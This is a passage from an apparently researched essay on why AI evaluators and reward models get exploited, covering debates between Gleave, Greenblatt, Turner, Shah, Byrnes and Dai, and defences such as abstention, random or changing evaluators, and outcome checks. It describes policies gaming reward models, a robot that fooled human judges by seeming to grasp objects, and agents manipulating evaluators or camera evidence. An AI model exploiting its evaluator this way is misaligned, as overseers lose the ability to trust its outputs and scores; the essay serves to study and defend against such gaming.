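Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, agreed that in this setting the problem is equivalent to needing more human judgements. At worst, he wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. But he thinks the number of judgements could be enormous. Suppose 20 tricks each raise the score, alone or in any combination. People need only 20 corrections if correcting a trick once carries over to every answer that uses it, but about a million if they have to correct each combination separately.

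Speed matters as well as quantity. The essay warns that a main system may exploit a helper faster than people can correct it. Suppose nothing limits how far the policy moves between updates, and the odds of an overrated output start at 1 to 999 and double every ten training steps.

| Steps since the last update | Share of outputs overrated | Expected number among 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
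| 50 | 3% | 6 |
| 100 | 51% | 101 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 200 |

If the evaluator is updated after 50 steps, there are only a few examples to train it on, though the policy has barely changed. By 200 steps there are many examples, but almost none of the policy's outputs are still good.

Gleave expects the demand for judgements to grow. He argues that training on human feedback mostly brings out abilities a language model already has, and that teaching a new, superhuman ability would take many more steps. Developers who couldn't afford fresh judgements for every step would have to rely on the reward model for longer. Greenblatt expects the opposite, because larger models have tended to need fewer judgements and companies have a commercial reason to continue that trend.

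*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR.AI, gives each of them some support. Among language models trained on adversarial examples, larger ones were clearly more robust, but size helped little among models trained only on clean data. Size may therefore make corrections more effective without removing the need for them. These tests used limited attacks, such as adding a few tokens to a spam email.

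*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) compared two training runs with equal amounts of human preference data. One run used only the original collection, and the other used a mixture that included judgements of answers from updated policies. People preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is evidence that fresh judgements help, but it doesn't show how often developers would have to collect them as models improve.

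Other experiments kept training the evaluator without fresh human judgements. Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward model twice on adversarial answers, which they found by a search using a second reward model, and their policies then improved for longer. Continued training of the judge also mattered in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, though its data came from reference answers. KataGo's developers and later researchers trained it against known attacks, and new adversaries still beat it. Those adversaries could search against a fixed version, so their success doesn't contradict Greenblatt's claim that retraining can keep up with a policy. He doesn't claim that retraining eventually produces a robust evaluator.

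He also suggested that methods without a separate reward model would avoid the problem. Gleave guessed that the problem would still be there, but implicit in the policy. Later experiments support Gleave's guess, because they found overoptimization with these methods too.

Gleave and Greenblatt also disagree about whether a temporary exploit leaves lasting damage. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a part of the policy that works against the designers, and that later corrections might make that part harder to detect. Greenblatt expects such effects to be mostly harmless. As a possible safeguard, Gleave proposed using the exploited policy only to collect judgements, then returning to an earlier copy of the policy and training it against the corrected reward model. The final policy would never have earned reward for that exploit, but developers would have to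 run the same stretch of training at least twice.

None of this works if people can't recognize the exploit. FAR.AI's researchers mention a robot that fooled its human judges by learning to look as if it were grasping an object. Fresh judgements of such outputs would reinforce the error.

### An agent that wants high grades

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against building agents whose main aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. Such an agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors, even if the evaluator is only a calculation within the agent's own planning. He compared a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. At first both behave well. As the second child gets smarter, he finds ways to raise his mother's opinion of him without working.

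Turner objects to agents that want the grade itself, not to grading an agent during training. A reward changes the agent's weights, but the trained agent doesn't necessarily want rewards. An agent rewarded for touching diamonds might come to want diamonds.

Turner's argument uses the *optimizer's curse*, which is that the highest-rated of many options tends to be overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the errors in their ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of five plans is overrated by 1.2 on average, and the best-rated of a million by 4.9. The curse does no harm here, because the plans are equally good. His conclusion requires some plans to be both terrible and vastly overrated, as in the cases of heavy-tailed or dependent errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed.

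He expects such plans to exist because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and some of them could manipulate a human evaluator. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. These are his personal estimates and don't follow from the theorems.

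Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that giving an agent the right values raises a similar problem. If the designers mistake a picture of a diamond for a diamond and reward it during training, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard. Shah also argued that an evaluator only needs to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan to search for its mistakes.

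Steven Byrnes accepted the argument for simple evaluators that never change, judge only consequences and face a huge range of unusual plans. But he pointed out that an agent with a slightly wrong idea of a diamond also looks to its programmers like one that has found a loophole. After they talked, Turner clarified that he meant agents that optimize only or mainly the evaluator's output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't such an agent.

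Wei Dai argued that even limited searching is risky, because people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and dangerous ideologies. He added that an AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as that society does. He also worried that an agent that held back from maximizing would lose to a competitor that didn't. Turner answered that searching every plan wastes effort, since the agent must also defend its evaluator against the worst plans it considers. He said a sensible agent would avoid the parts of the search where its judgement is unreliable.

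Turner's advice would stop only one of the searches discussed here, the search by the agent's own planning, which could continue long after training. It would not stop the search by the training algorithm, which took place in the reward-model experiments whether or not the policy wanted a high score. An agent that wants diamonds must also get that aim from some training signal, and errors in the signal can distort the aim. The agent's idea of a diamond would still have errors, perhaps close to ordinary cases, but the agent would have no reason to look for them.

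### Evaluators that may abstain

An evaluator could abstain on inputs it flags as suspicious. The error region would then contain only the inputs it scored wrongly. If it abstained on every input it would otherwise have misjudged, the region would be empty and the error-region theorem would no longer apply.

The same geometry applies to abstentions. If a classifier abstains on 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere, about 99% of points lie within 0.21 of an abstention. An attacker can therefore make the classifier abstain on almost any input, though this doesn't produce a false verdict. That would be a nuisance for a spam filter, but a policy gains nothing from an abstention that earns no reward.

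Knowing when to abstain is difficult. Florian Tramèr proved in 2021 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose an evaluator gives the right label to an original input x and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the right label or abstains. It is possible to turn this evaluator into a classifier that never abstains:

- take an altered input within ε/2 of x;
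- search every point within ε/2 of the altered input until the evaluator gives a label;
- use that label.

The search always finds a label, because x itself is in range. Every point it examines is within ε of x, so the label is correct. A detector that works at distance ε can therefore be turned into a classifier that works at ε/2. If a detector succeeded on 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a maximum change of 16/255, some classifier would have 80% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best model on the public leaderboard in 2021 had 66%.

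The proof doesn't show that detection is equally hard in practice, because searching every nearby point would take far too long. It also concerns altered versions of ordinary inputs. Outputs unlike anything in the training data may be easier to recognize, but an evaluator that rejected all of them would also reject new and better solutions.

Partial detection makes errors rarer without removing them. If one output in 1,000 is overrated and abstention catches 99% of those, one in 100,000 remains. Best-of-n then needs about 100 times as many draws to find one, and a policy that always produces one must diverge by at least 11.5 nats instead of 6.9. If the remaining errors outscore all good outputs, a long enough search still selects one.

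Dai proposed abstention in answer to Turner, saying he would return an error message instead of rating a plan he couldn't safely judge. Turner replied that this works only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust. That standard seems too strict for a search of limited length, because partial detection can slow such a search considerably, as the calculation above shows. It is more reasonable for Turner's own case of an agent that can search every plan.

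### Evaluators that change or that developers draw at random

Suppose developers score each output with one of ten reward models, chosen at random. The error-region theorem still applies to each model separately, but it doesn't guarantee that a single altered input will fool whichever model they draw. A policy also can't tailor its output to the chosen model.

This protects less over a long training run than it seems to. Training raises the average score, and the average of ten fixed reward models is itself a fixed reward function. The policy therefore moves towards errors that the models share, as it would with an ensemble that averages their scores. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about reversed rankings also applies to this average, with the same two exceptions.

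*Rubric Dropout*, for example, randomly removes criteria from a judge's list. If each criterion is equally likely to remain, an answer's expected score is proportional to its score on the full list, so both scores rank answers in the same order. This may be why the method reduced the fall in gold score on science questions by less than a quarter.

A new evaluator is more useful after the search has ended. If developers select an output with one reward model and check it with another, the search can't have adapted to the second model's errors. This advantage is lost if they keep searching until an output passes, because the second model is then part of the search. The check also fails if the two models share errors. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training.

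Replacing the evaluator during training interrupts the search in a similar way. A policy that has learned to exploit one version has to search again when the next version scores that exploit correctly. But if the new version repeats an older mistake, the policy can return to the older exploit, so developers need to keep examples of past errors in the training data. Diversity also made exploitation harder in two simple simulated games, where a new adversary needed more training to beat players that had trained against a varied population of opponents. Larger populations gave more protection.

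### Evaluators that see outcomes

An evaluator can also judge what an output does. For example, it can run a program instead of guessing from the code whether it works. Its input is then both the program and the result of running it.

The error-region theorem may still hold for such pairs of programs and results, but its conclusion matters less. Even if most pairs lie close to one that the evaluator misjudges, that pair may combine a program with a result the program would never produce. A policy can't create such a pair, because it chooses only the program and the computer determines the result. A proof for this case would have to consider only pairs that can occur.

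Search can still exploit a limited set of tests. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests. If a search tries 1,000 such programs with independent faults against the same 100 tests, the chance that at least one passes is above 99%. Running 100 new tests on the program that passed would detect its fault 99.4% of the time, but here too, the new tests lose this reliability once the search starts using their results to choose programs.

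A policy may also be able to change the evidence of an outcome without changing the outcome. Shah's picture of a diamond is an example, since an evaluator that uses a camera might accept a picture placed in front of the lens. The robot that only seemed to grasp an object misled human judges in a similar way. In both cases the evaluator has to infer the outcome from a recording, so a search can find recordings that lead it to the wrong conclusion.

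An evaluator also can't see a plan's outcome until someone carries out the plan. Developers can run a faulty program in isolation and delete it. They can't do the same with a plan whose harm is irreversible or takes years to appear, so for those plans the evaluator has to rely on a prediction. A search can again find plans that exploit errors in that prediction, as happened with the learned world models that misjudged which path was safe.
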